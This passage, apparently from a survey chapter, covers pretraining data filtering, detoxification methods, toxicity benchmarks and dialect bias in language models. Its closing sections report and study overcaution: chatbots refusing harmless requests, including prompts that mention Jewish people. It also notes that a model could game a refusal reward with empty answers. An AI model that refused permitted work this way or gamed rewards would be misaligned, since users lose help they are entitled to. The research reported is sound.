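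The smaller differences in the table may be noise. The two reported sets of results for a model trained on all of C4 differ by almost 2 points on one test. The large falls in toxic output are clearly not noise, but they were measured with Perspective, which was also used to choose the pages to remove. If Perspective wrongly scores a dialect as abusive, a model that has stopped using the dialect will look less toxic.

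### Why some toxic text can make a model easier to control

Longpre and colleagues measured toxic output before the training that teaches a model how to behave. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether toxic training text makes that later stage easier.

Their reasoning starts from how a model stores concepts. As it processes text, a model produces long lists of internal numbers, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

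$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

If three concepts have directions in a plane and two of those directions are 20° apart, those two each have an entanglement of 0.94. The third direction, 80° from the nearer of them, has an entanglement of only 0.17. Pushing the model along either of the first two directions would change the other's concept almost as much as its own, while pushing along the third would change little else.

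Li and colleagues studied what determines the overlap by training tiny models that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. When one group of patterns was rare in the training data, its overlap was high, but it fell towards that of the other patterns as they added examples of the group. They suspected that toxicity is similarly rare in a heavily filtered corpus, and that suppressing it therefore also damages unrelated abilities.

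They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a constant amount of C4 text, raising the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25%. After training, they tried several methods of reducing toxicity, including steering. They found the 30 internal components whose activity best separated toxic from harmless text, and steered the model by shifting that activity away from toxicity as the model generated text.

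The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is Perspective's rating, from 0 to 100, of what the models wrote in response to ToxiGen prompts. The perplexity figures are for ordinary web text and are converted here from the loss in the paper.

| Later treatment | Toxicity, C4 only | Perplexity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Perplexity, 10% 4chan |
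|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 13.5 | 49.5 | 13.7 |
| Polite instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 13.7 | 29.1 | 13.7 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 13.9 | 16.3 | 14.2 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 15.2 | 8.2 | 17.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 17.8 | 2.6 | 25.3 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 14.6 | 37.6 | 15.0 |
| Training on better and worse answers | 38.9 | 15.0 | 27.5 | 15.3 |

Without later treatment, the 4chan model was more toxic than the C4 model. With steering it was much less toxic, even when steering raised the two models' perplexity by similar amounts: medium steering reduced its toxicity to 8.2, while strong steering left the C4 model at 19.8. The 4chan text helped much less when the later treatment was training on example answers, a very common method. Toxicity after steering was lowest with 10% 4chan text and rose again beyond that, though Li and colleagues say developers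 should find the best share for their own models by experiment.

This is good evidence that a model needs examples of toxicity to represent it well. It is weaker evidence against filtering the web, because the researchers added text from one notorious forum to a corpus that was already filtered. The pages that filters delete include abuse, pornography, medical guides and much else, and restoring them might have a different effect. A developer who trained on the forum text and released the model without later treatment would also be releasing a more toxic model.

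### When no filter is best

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether developers need to filter web text at all. They took random samples of Common Crawl, the largest with 10 billion tokens, and compared the raw text with filtered versions by training models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on its text many times over to find the best result each version could give, however much computing that took.

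One study tested five filters on a sample of 670 million tokens. The strictest kept 2.1%, or about 14 million tokens. The smallest model seemed unlikely ever to do better when trained on the raw text than on four of the five filtered versions. But models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the raw text than on any filtered version, because a large model soon learns what it can from a small, clean collection and can keep learning from the raw text.

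The researchers also shuffled the words on extra web pages and added these pages to the sample. With enough training, most of these additions improved the 330-million-parameter model, even though the text was nonsense. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris", so a model can learn that the words are related.

A simplified mathematical model in the paper shows why size matters. Suppose the text contains $\rho$ independent patterns with strengths $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots \geq \sigma_\rho$, and the model has room for $r$ of them. Its lowest possible error is

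$$\sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho} \sigma_j^2 + \text{noise}.$$

A model with room for two patterns can learn two useful ones of strengths 3 and 2. If junk adds a pattern of strength 2.5, the model learns that instead of the useful pattern of strength 2. A model with room for three would learn all three, so the junk would not displace anything useful.

Mohri and colleagues project that, for the full 240 trillion tokens in their version of Common Crawl, training on raw text would beat training on a standard filtered version at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. This is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. They cite a forecast that the largest runs will reach $10^{29}$ by 2030, so most developers would still have reason to filter then.

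These results concern text quality and provide little evidence about toxicity. The filters removed repetitive, non-English or poorly written pages, and the researchers tested the models on standard benchmarks and on how well they predicted three collections of fairly clean text. They did not test what the models wrote when provoked, and did not train them further in how to behave. Mohri and colleagues also expect false text to do harm if it looks just like good text. They found that pages contradicting the answers to exam questions were rare, but did not check for false claims about minority groups, which are more relevant here.

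Filtering for quality can help developers who have more text than they can train on. In *TBDFILTERING*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) trained models with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens chosen from much larger collections. With equal computing power, models trained on pages chosen for quality did better on eight benchmarks than models trained on random pages.

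One method groups similar pages and has a language model grade a sample from each group. It keeps the whole group if the sample is clearly good, discards it if the sample is clearly bad, and splits mixed groups to try again. This saves a lot of grading, but a toxicity filter built the same way could discard a few thoughtful pages because they were grouped with mostly abusive ones about the same subject.

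### Removing words instead of pages

A developer can also keep a page and remove only the harmful words. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this on medical text, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They wanted models that were poor at medicine but still good at related subjects such as biology.

A small classifier marked each medical token in a collection of educational web pages. It used the words on both sides, since "virus" can refer to a disease or to a computer program. The researchers then treated the marked tokens in one of two ways:

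- With loss masking, the model can read a marked token as context, but training does not teach it to predict that token.
- With removal, a placeholder also replaces the token, so the model never sees it.

If a toxicity classifier marked only the word "idiots" in the complaint about the water office, either method would keep the mentions of the double bill and the unanswered letter in the training data. A page filter would delete the complaint and everything else on the page.

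In models with 521 million parameters, removing words reduced ability in biology less than removing whole documents did, for the same loss of medical ability. This advantage grew with model size. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with word removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored near chance.

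Word removal also made the model easier to control. Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The word-filtered model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and did not refuse ordinary questions notably more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

Medicine and toxicity are different problems, so this need not contradict the finding that models must see toxic text to recognise it. A model that has never learned medicine can refuse whatever looks unfamiliar, but toxic sentences consist mostly of ordinary words that a filtered model has still seen many times. "Women, back to the kitchen!" contains no unusual words, so a model has to know how people use such sentences to recognise it as an insult. Rathi and Radford give much the same explanation. In a further test,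 their filtered models could tell medical text from other text but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease.

Losing less harmless text seems to be the benefit most likely to carry over. A biased classifier might still mark "ass" in "I saw his ass yesterday", but the model would lose one word of African American English instead of a whole page. Loss masking looks especially suitable because an insult could stay in the context, letting the model learn how people answer it without being trained to write it. Finding out whether this works would require tests on toxic text.

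### Rewriting hate speech before training

A developer can also rewrite toxic text and train on the new version. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, do this with a method called soft contrastive decoding. Like MaRCo, it uses a model trained on toxic text to identify words to avoid, but it writes a whole new sentence instead of filling gaps. It works as follows:

1. A small language model learns from a collection of hate speech. A larger one, the base model, receives a toxic sentence and an instruction to rewrite it.
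2. Before each new token, both models score every token that could come next. The program measures how far their predictions differ, $\delta$, and converts this into a strength between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha = \frac{\ln(1+\delta)}{1+\ln(1+\delta)}.$$

3. The program selects the tokens that the toxic model favours most relative to the base model. A larger $\alpha$ means that it selects more of them, up to a limit.
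4. It lowers the base model's score for each selected token $i$ and leaves the other scores alone:

$$s'_i = s_i^{\text{base}} - \alpha\,|s_i^{\text{toxic}}|.$$

5. It repeats the process to get several rewrites, and keeps the one with the best average of non-toxicity and similarity to the original.

Suppose the base model gives "idiots" a score of 5 and "staff" a score of 4. If these are the only candidates, it writes "idiots" 73% of the time. With $\delta$ set to 1, $\alpha$ is about 0.41. If the toxic model gives "idiots" a score of 6 and the program selects that word, the base model's score for it falls from 5 to about 2.5. The base model then writes "staff" 81% of the time. Where the two models agree, $\alpha$ is close to 0, so the program changes very little.

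Shao and colleagues rewrote a hate speech dataset this way and fine-tuned four existing models on the result. The table shows each model before and after fine-tuning. The second column gives the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic. A separate model was used to compute the perplexity of the output, so a higher number suggests less fluent writing.

| Model | Chance of toxic output | Perplexity of output | Accuracy on exam questions |
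|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54% → 18% | 17.5 → 21.5 | 31.8% → 30.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 59% → 16% | 7.5 → 18.4 | 40.9% → 38.6% |
| OPT-6.7B | 79% → 16% | 16.7 → 22.9 | 34.1% → 32.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 59% → 13% | 10.7 → 25.0 | 39.3% → 35.1% |

Toxicity fell sharply, including for prompts about disabled people, a group the researchers had left out of the rewritten data. But the writing also became duller, as critics of mass rewriting fear. The variety of word pairs in the output fell by at least 40% in every model.

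Most of the reduction in toxicity came from the decoding step. GPT2-XL had a 48% chance of toxic output after training on rewrites made with the instruction alone, and a 26% chance when the rewriting also used soft contrastive decoding. Similarity to the original text hardly changed, although that measure misses many errors of meaning. The decoding step made almost no difference when the base model had 7 billion parameters instead of 3 billion, so it may add little with the large models that developers would use today.

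The experiment further trained four already pretrained models on text that consisted entirely of rewritten hate speech, so it did not test rewriting a whole training corpus. It shows that civil sentences about minority groups can teach a model to write more civilly, but not what a model would lose if the same program rewrote forums, novels and court reports. The toxicity classifier that helped choose the rewrites was also used to score the models, which probably makes the improvement look larger.

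### Rewriting unsafe and low-quality pages

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models from scratch on rewritten text. They scored each web page for harm from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures. They then trained the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Finally, they gave the models ordinary training on maths problems, which can weaken earlier safety training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after the maths training.

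| Text for pretraining | Complied with harmful requests | Average on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All the original pages | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Adding rewritten pages with scores of 1 to 3 | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Adding refusals based on pages with scores of 4 and 5 | 25.1% | not given |
| Adding essays that explain why such requests are harmful | 20.0% | 42.9% |

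Deleting every page with any sign of harm made the model easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues think this happened because the model had never seen harmful text and so had not learned how to respond to it. This fits the findings on toxicity, but the test measured whether the model complied with requests for things like malware, not whether it was rude. Each later step added both more text and a new kind of text, so the table can't show exactly how much each kind contributed.

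The largest further gain came from labelling. The researchers inserted a special marker at random in harmful text, at about 5% of positions, so that the model learned to predict the marker near harmful content. When the model wrote an answer, a program discarded the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker. Compliance fell to about 8%, but stayed around 30% when the researchers introduced the marker only after pretraining.

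The paper's own example shows what rewriting can lose. The original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and says that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a parent gently tells a child about a picture "from a long time ago". The opening of the conversation explains that lynching was racist and cruel but omits the town, the year and the number of victims. A model trained only on rewrites like this would learn that lynching was wrong but would learn little about what happened.

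False positives matter for rewriting too. One model that Maini and colleagues tried as a grader gave a harm score of 4 to a cheerful article about robotic sunglasses, because it misread a joke about the sun as suggesting self-harm. The researchers chose a better grader, but they combined it with a second classifier and always used the higher score, to miss as little harm as possible. In a system like theirs, a wrongly flagged page could be turned into a lecture or a refusal.

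Rewriting has a stronger record with text that is low-quality but harmless. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 identify the purpose of each web page and write a better version. They mixed the best 10% of the rewrites with the best 10% of the original pages. Training on this mix raised average scores on 22 tasks by 1.0 point for a 1-billion-parameter model, 1.3 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with training on the original pages alone. About 82% of the added text came from pages that a quality filter would have discarded.

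Rewrites worked as a supplement to the original pages, not a replacement. Models with 1 and 3 billion parameters did worse when trained only on rewrites than when trained on the best original pages. The method also lets Llama draw on its own knowledge, so some of the gain may come from facts missing from the original pages. *RePro* (2025) addresses this by rewarding the rewriter during training for staying faithful to the source.

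Rewriting is also expensive. A common estimate is that a model needs about two operations per parameter to write a token and six per parameter to learn from one. For the largest experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, with 345 billion tokens of original text and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion, the ratio of rewriting to training is roughly

$$\frac{2 \times 70 \times 345}{6 \times 7 \times 138} \approx 8,$$

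if the rewrites were about as long as the originals. Rewriting the text therefore took around eight times as much computing as training the model. The ratio would be much lower for a large model, and developers can reuse the rewrites, but a toxicity filter that rewrites only flagged pages would cost far less.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement about toxic text disappears once later training is considered. Before that stage, models trained on less toxic text generally produce less of it. The dispute is about what happens when developers then try to suppress toxicity that the model may or may not represent clearly. Removing all harmful text seems to make suppression harder. In medicine, however, word-level removal made it easier, as the model only had to detect that a subject was unfamiliar.

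The disagreement over quality filtering is mostly about how much text is available. Suppose a developer has the compute to train on 1 trillion tokens and a filter that keeps the best 10%. If the collection has 50 trillion tokens, the filter leaves 5 trillion, more than the developer can use, so no text needs to be repeated. If the collection has 1 trillion, the filter leaves 100 billion, and the developer would have to train on each page ten times. Earlier research cited by Nguyen and colleagues found that the benefit of repetition shrinks after about four passes. Keeping 25% of the pages would reduce the number of passes to four. Shortages like this are most likely in languages and dialects with little text online, where filters also tend to make the most mistakes.

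Model size also matters, but its effect on toxicity is uncertain. Larger models tolerate low-quality text better, which favours looser quality filters. These experiments have not shown that they also tolerate toxic text better, since the models that Longpre, Li and Maini trained had at most 1.7 billion parameters. A larger model might learn to recognise toxicity from the few examples that a strict filter misses, but it might also learn to imitate them.

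### A decision guide

| Situation | Treatment that the evidence favours | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People will use the model without later safety training | Remove the most toxic pages with a classifier, up to about 14% of a corpus like C4 | Longpre and colleagues |
| The model will have later safety training, or will help moderators | Keep some toxic text and mark it as harmful | Li and colleagues; Maini and colleagues |
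| There is more text than the developer can afford to use | Filter strictly for quality, and check toxicity separately | Busa-Fekete and colleagues; Longpre and colleagues |
| There is too little text | Loosen the quality filter, and add rewrites of poor pages | Mohri and colleagues; Nguyen and colleagues |
| The model should lack a body of dangerous knowledge | Remove the relevant words instead of whole pages | Rathi and Radford |
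| Flagged pages contain facts that are rare elsewhere | Keep the original with a warning, or rewrite it and check every fact | No direct comparison |

The first row gives a share of pages because a threshold of 0.7 on Perspective isn't equivalent to 0.7 on another classifier. The right share depends on how toxic the unfiltered corpus is.

A developer will usually test these choices on small models first. Small models benefit more from strict quality filters than large ones do, so the trial should include at least two sizes and extrapolate the trend to the size of the planned model. It should also apply the planned safety training before measuring toxicity, because that training can reverse the ranking of two corpora. Finally, it should measure perplexity on text that speakers of minority dialects have confirmed as their own. None of the results above include that measurement, so a developer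 who relied on them alone could choose a filter that improves every average but makes the model worse for those speakers.

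## Reducing toxicity in what a model writes

A language model can write toxic text even if its developer filtered the training corpus, so developers also intervene after pretraining. They have five main options:

- Ban words. While the model writes, a program sets the probability of every word on a list to zero.
- Shift probabilities. The program makes toxic words less likely without ruling them out.
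- Steer internal features. The program changes the internal numbers from which the model calculates its next word.
- Train on preferences. The developer collects judgments of which of two answers is better, then adjusts the model to make answers of the preferred kind more likely.
- Screen finished answers. A detector scores what the model has written, and a program withholds the answer if the score is too high. Alternatively, the model writes several answers and the program keeps the least toxic.

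Only preference training changes the model permanently. A developer can adjust the strength of the other four methods at any time. All five depend on somebody's list, labels or ratings of toxic text, and any bias in those can affect what the model writes.

### Shifting the next word's probability

Let $p(x)$ be the model's probability for $x$ as the next token. Suppose a classifier also gives each candidate a score $m(x)$, which is higher if adding that candidate would make the text less toxic. The program then replaces the model's probabilities with

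$$p'(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta m(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{\beta m(y)}},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the shift. If $\beta$ is 0, nothing changes.

Suppose a model has written "The people at the water office are" and the next word is either "useless", with a probability of 75%, or "slow", with 25%. The classifier scores "useless" 0.2 and "slow" 0.8. The probability of "slow" rises to 38% when $\beta$ is 1, 87% when it is 5, and 99% when it is 10. A large $\beta$ can also promote a harmless word that fits the sentence badly, so it tends to produce awkward text.

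Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, proved that this formula is the best compromise between a high average score and staying close to the model's original probabilities. It maximises

$$\sum_x p'(x)\,m(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{KL}(p' \,\|\, p),$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. A common form of preference training pursues the same compromise, but it does so during training, so changing the goal means training the model again.

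### RealToxicityPrompts

Researchers have mostly compared these methods on one test, *RealToxicityPrompts*. To build it, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale. They used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts were themselves toxic.

A model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective scores each one for toxicity. The test has two measures. Maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more.

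Both measures describe a model's worst output, so they can make the model look more abusive than a typical user would find it. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, had a toxicity probability of 48% on non-toxic prompts. A model that wrote toxic text in only 2.6% of its continuations could get the same result, because one toxic continuation out of 25 is enough for a prompt to count. GPT-3, which was over a thousand times larger, did no better, at 50%.

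The table shows the toxicity probability for GPT-2 after several treatments.

| Treatment | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 48% |
| Word ban | 81% | 43% |
| Fixed boost for words typical of non-toxic text | 80% | 39% |
| Further training on non-toxic web pages | 59% | 23% |
| PPLM, which steers internal numbers | 49% | 17% |

The word ban used the same list as C4's filter and barely helped. PPLM ("plug and play language models") did best. Before each token, it adjusts the model's internal numbers in the direction that lowers the toxicity a classifier predicts from them. But PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2, so Gehman and colleagues generated only 10 continuations per prompt with it. This gave PPLM fewer chances to produce a toxic continuation, so it looks better in this table than it should.

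### When a lower score stops meaning less toxicity

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, examined whether people would agree with these scores. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and tried three ways to reduce toxicity. For some models, they removed every page that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 before training, which left 85%, 57% or 22% of the pages. The second method was PPLM. The third was a screening program that had the model write up to four continuations and stopped when a separate classifier rated one almost certainly harmless.

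| Treatment | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| Strictest corpus filter | 41% | 17% |
| Screening | 31% | 5% |
| Strictest corpus filter and screening | 8% | 1% |

Screening did better than filtering 78% of the corpus away, and together they almost eliminated toxic continuations of harmless prompts, according to Perspective.

At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations per treatment. On average, their ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, so the treatments did reduce toxicity. But after strong treatment, the raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Many of these mentioned minority groups. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 from the most strictly filtered model.

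The score therefore becomes unreliable once most of the real abuse is gone. A developer who kept trying to lower it would increasingly be training the model not to mention gay people, and the lower score would look like progress.

The strictest filter also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered one with 417 million parameters, less than a third of its size. Its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Its perplexity rose by about 19% on the least toxic web pages and by about 146% on the most toxic. Raters still found its writing nearly as grammatical and easy to understand as before, so someone reading a few samples would probably not have noticed the decline.

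Filtering worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors equally well, but after filtering it did worse on those about actresses. Among ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, and predictions for them worsened the most. Predictions also worsened more for tweets in African American English (AAE) than for white-aligned tweets, although the unfiltered model already predicted the AAE tweets much less well.

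Automatic scoring also distorted the results. After the strictest filtering, 22% of prompts in African American English and 14% of white-aligned prompts led to at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic, but human raters found similar levels of toxicity for both dialects in a small sample.

Perplexity can miss bias altogether when a program screens finished text. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a screen accepts every text with a probability of at least $\epsilon$, the perplexity of a text of $n$ tokens rises by a factor of at most

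$$\epsilon^{-1/n}.$$

A screen that rejected 99% of texts about actresses would raise the perplexity of a 100-token text about an actress by less than 5%. So a small rise in perplexity for one group doesn't rule out a problem, though a large rise is good evidence of one.

### Dialect and identity words

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) measured the same kind of loss for methods applied after pretraining. They used a version of GPT-2 and pairs of harmless tweets with the same content in AAE and white-aligned English. They also collected harmless tweets that mentioned minority groups with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

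PPLM multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities. The gap grew with the strength of the treatment. Another method, GeDi, uses a second, smaller language model to shift probabilities. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English without GeDi, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest GeDi setting tested.

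At GeDi's default strength, perplexity was close to infinite, too high for any developer to release the model, so Xu and colleagues used a setting a hundred times weaker for their main comparison. Part of the rise in perplexity on all tweets probably came from training the methods on news comments and testing them on Twitter. But neither the strength setting nor the change of domain explains why perplexity rose more on the AAE version of a tweet than on the white-aligned version.

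Human raters noticed the difference too. Xu and colleagues gave each model the first half of a tweet, and three crowdworkers compared its continuation with one from untreated GPT-2. The treated models wrote less toxic text, but most wrote less fluently. Their continuations were worse for AAE prompts than for white-aligned ones on every measure of quality, and tended to stray from the topic whichever method was used. When the prompt was in AAE, raters chose GeDi's continuation as the more on-topic one only half as often as when it was white-aligned. One GeDi continuation of an AAE tweet began "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors".

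Xu and colleagues traced the bias to the labelled comments used by all the methods, where African American English (AAE) and the names of minority groups appear too often among the toxic examples. Further training on the non-toxic examples makes a model less likely to produce AAE as well as abuse. A classifier trained on the same labels steers the model away from both.

The formula for shifting probabilities can turn a slight bias into a large one. Suppose a model has written "She" and is equally likely to continue with "at", as in "She at the library studying", or with "is", but a biased classifier scores "at" 0.45 and "is" 0.55. With the same classifier, the model writes "is" 52% of the time when $\beta$ is 1, 73% when it is 10, and 99% when it is 50, so the dialect form almost disappears.

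### Using a model's own sense of toxicity

Most methods for shifting probabilities need a second model to judge each candidate, which slows writing down. Ko and colleagues instead used the language model's own internal numbers. Their method, SASA, works in three steps:

1. The language model reads two million labelled comments, and a program records its internal numbers for each one.
2. The program calculates the boundary that best separates toxic comments from harmless ones in the space of those numbers.
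3. As the model writes, the program checks which side of the boundary each candidate token would put the text on, and how far from it. This distance, after rescaling, becomes the score $m(x)$.

The test used the RealToxicityPrompts sentences that had led every early model to write something toxic. The comparison method, RAD, uses a separate model to score the candidates.

| Llama 2 with | Maximum toxicity | Perplexity of output |
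|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.870 | 5.3 |
| RAD | 0.481 | 7.3 |
| SASA | 0.426 | 7.2 |
| SASA and a ban on 403 words | 0.178 | 19.7 |

Ko and colleagues found that SASA removed slightly more toxicity than RAD for the same loss of fluency, and ran in 3.1 hours compared with RAD's 5.6. Adding a word ban more than halved the remaining toxicity but made the output far less natural. The test prompts often stop just before a swear word, so a ban can remove the obvious next word and leave only words that barely fit. The loss of naturalness might be much smaller for ordinary prompts.

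Even without the ban, SASA can change what a text is about. One prompt quotes the start of a man's abusive message to a woman, "you have no". Untreated Llama 2 continued with how much he hated her. With SASA, the sentence became "you have no idea what it's like to live with an eating disorder". This is fluent and civil, but it has nothing to do with the insult before it, so it would be a poor way to continue a news report about harassment.

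SASA worked even better on a safety-trained version of Llama 3.1, cutting maximum toxicity from 0.727 to 0.234. The training may have given the model a clearer internal distinction between toxic and harmless text for SASA to use.

SASA's boundary still depends on the labels. Ko and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if even one rater had called it toxic, which made 30% of the comments toxic. Yue's rule, which requires half the raters to agree, gave 7.6% for comments from the same archive. The broader rule catches mild abuse, but it also includes every comment that a single rater misread as toxic. Ko and colleagues checked for bias by comparing continuations of sentences about men and women, and SASA evened out a gap found in untreated Llama 2. That check doesn't test whether SASA also suppresses AAE.

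### Steering with sparse autoencoders

A word ban prevents a model from using a slur even to explain why it is offensive. Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, tried to reduce toxic writing without removing the model's knowledge of toxic language. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal numbers into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as profanity.

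To find the relevant features, they ran a string of profane and derogatory words through the model, noted which features responded and discarded the irrelevant ones by hand. This left three to eight features in each layer they studied. If $h$ is the model's internal state and $v$ is the direction of a toxic feature, steering replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h - \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The program can do this at every token, throughout any text that activates the feature, or only at the tokens that activate it.

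Results depended heavily on the model. In GPT-2, strong steering at every token brought toxicity close to zero, but nearly all the output was incoherent. Incoherent text scores low on toxicity, so the score alone would have made this look like a success. Steering only texts that activated a toxic feature kept more of the output readable but removed less toxicity. Gemma 2, a newer Google model with 2 billion parameters, stayed about as fluent as before while its toxicity fell to 0.11, lower than with preference training or any other method compared.

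Steering also left the models' general ability largely intact. Across seven standard benchmarks, the largest drop was about 6 points for GPT-2 and 2 points for Gemma. Goyal and colleagues then asked a chat version of Gemma about the history of a swear word and why racial slurs cause harm. With steering, it gave much the same explanations as it did without, but censored or misspelled some of the offensive words.

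This is encouraging for teachers, moderators and others who need to discuss abuse, but the researchers judged only a small set of answers, by reading them rather than scoring them. They also defined toxicity mainly as profanity and insults, so the features they found may do little against politely worded hatred. More detailed autoencoders worked slightly less well. With 65,000 features instead of 16,000, the concept of toxicity split across several features, and steering with any one of them removed less toxicity. Steering with their sum recovered most of the loss.

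### What developers test now

RealToxicityPrompts is still common in research, and both Ko and Goyal used it. But it tests how a model finishes sentences written by people, while most people now use language models as chatbots that answer requests.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from difficult conversations of the kind users have with its chatbots. OpenAI introduced it because recent models scored so well on the older tests that further progress no longer showed. The test mainly measures the share of responses that don't break the company's safety policies. Because OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly, the scores don't show how often users see a harmful answer.

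Developers test the model separately from the screening around it. OpenAI says it combines trained refusals, classifiers that screen the system's use, and later checks for misuse. For the system card, it tested the model without those classifiers, so a good score should reflect the model's training.

OpenAI and Anthropic also measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than its predecessors to refuse them or to add needlessly judgmental warnings. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 0.33% of legitimate requests about elections. Claude Opus 5.5 refused none of the harmless requests in a test about eating disorders.

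### Needless refusal

A chatbot that refuses a harmless request makes the same kind of error as a detector that flags harmless text. Stronger safety training makes a model refuse more harmful requests, but it can also make the model refuse harmless ones that resemble them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", which is a question about stopping a computer program.

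*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both kinds of error in 21 open models. The table shows some of its results on OR-Bench, a set of requests designed to test the boundary.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3% | 4.4% |
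| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across all the models, the rates of harmful answers and needless refusals were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.03. Qwen 2.5 made few errors of either kind, while Airavata made many of both, so a developer doesn't have to accept frequent needless refusals to get a safe model. The figures for harmful answers are less certain than those for refusals, because the judgments of the two language models used to assess the responses often differed on harmful answers but matched closely on refusals.

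The problem with identity words remains in some of these models. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latino people, compared with 8.6% of all harmless prompts in the test. Given a prompt in which the writer was proud to be Jewish, Llama 3 8B replied that it couldn't write anything that might seem discriminatory. The models also gave weaker protection against attacks on disabled people. Al Hasan and Biswas suspect that safety training contains many examples of racial and religious hatred but too few about disability.

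*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six of the best chatbots, including Claude Opus 5. These are newer than most of the models in that audit. They refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older set that includes many harmless questions with alarming words. But they refused 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals. The best chatbots now rarely refuse easy cases, such as a question about killing a Python process, but they still often refuse harmless requests that are unusual or ambiguous.

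A separate classifier that screens prompts may cause many of the remaining failures. On the hardest part of OR-Bench, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts to Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of the failures therefore came from the classifier, and training the model further wouldn't fix them.

Models can refuse harmless prompts far more often in fields that developers consider dangerous. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test about biological research, Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless prompts 91.7% of the time, although the test had only 12 of them, each repeated five times. Developers worry much more about biological weapons than about rudeness, so this result is weak evidence of how the same model handles toxic language.

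When the model itself refuses harmless prompts, training can reward it for answering them. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), one program scores how helpful the answer to a harmless prompt is, another checks whether it is a refusal, and the reward is the average of the two. Without the helpfulness score, the model could earn the reward by giving an empty answer instead of refusing.

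### Dialect gaps in current chatbots

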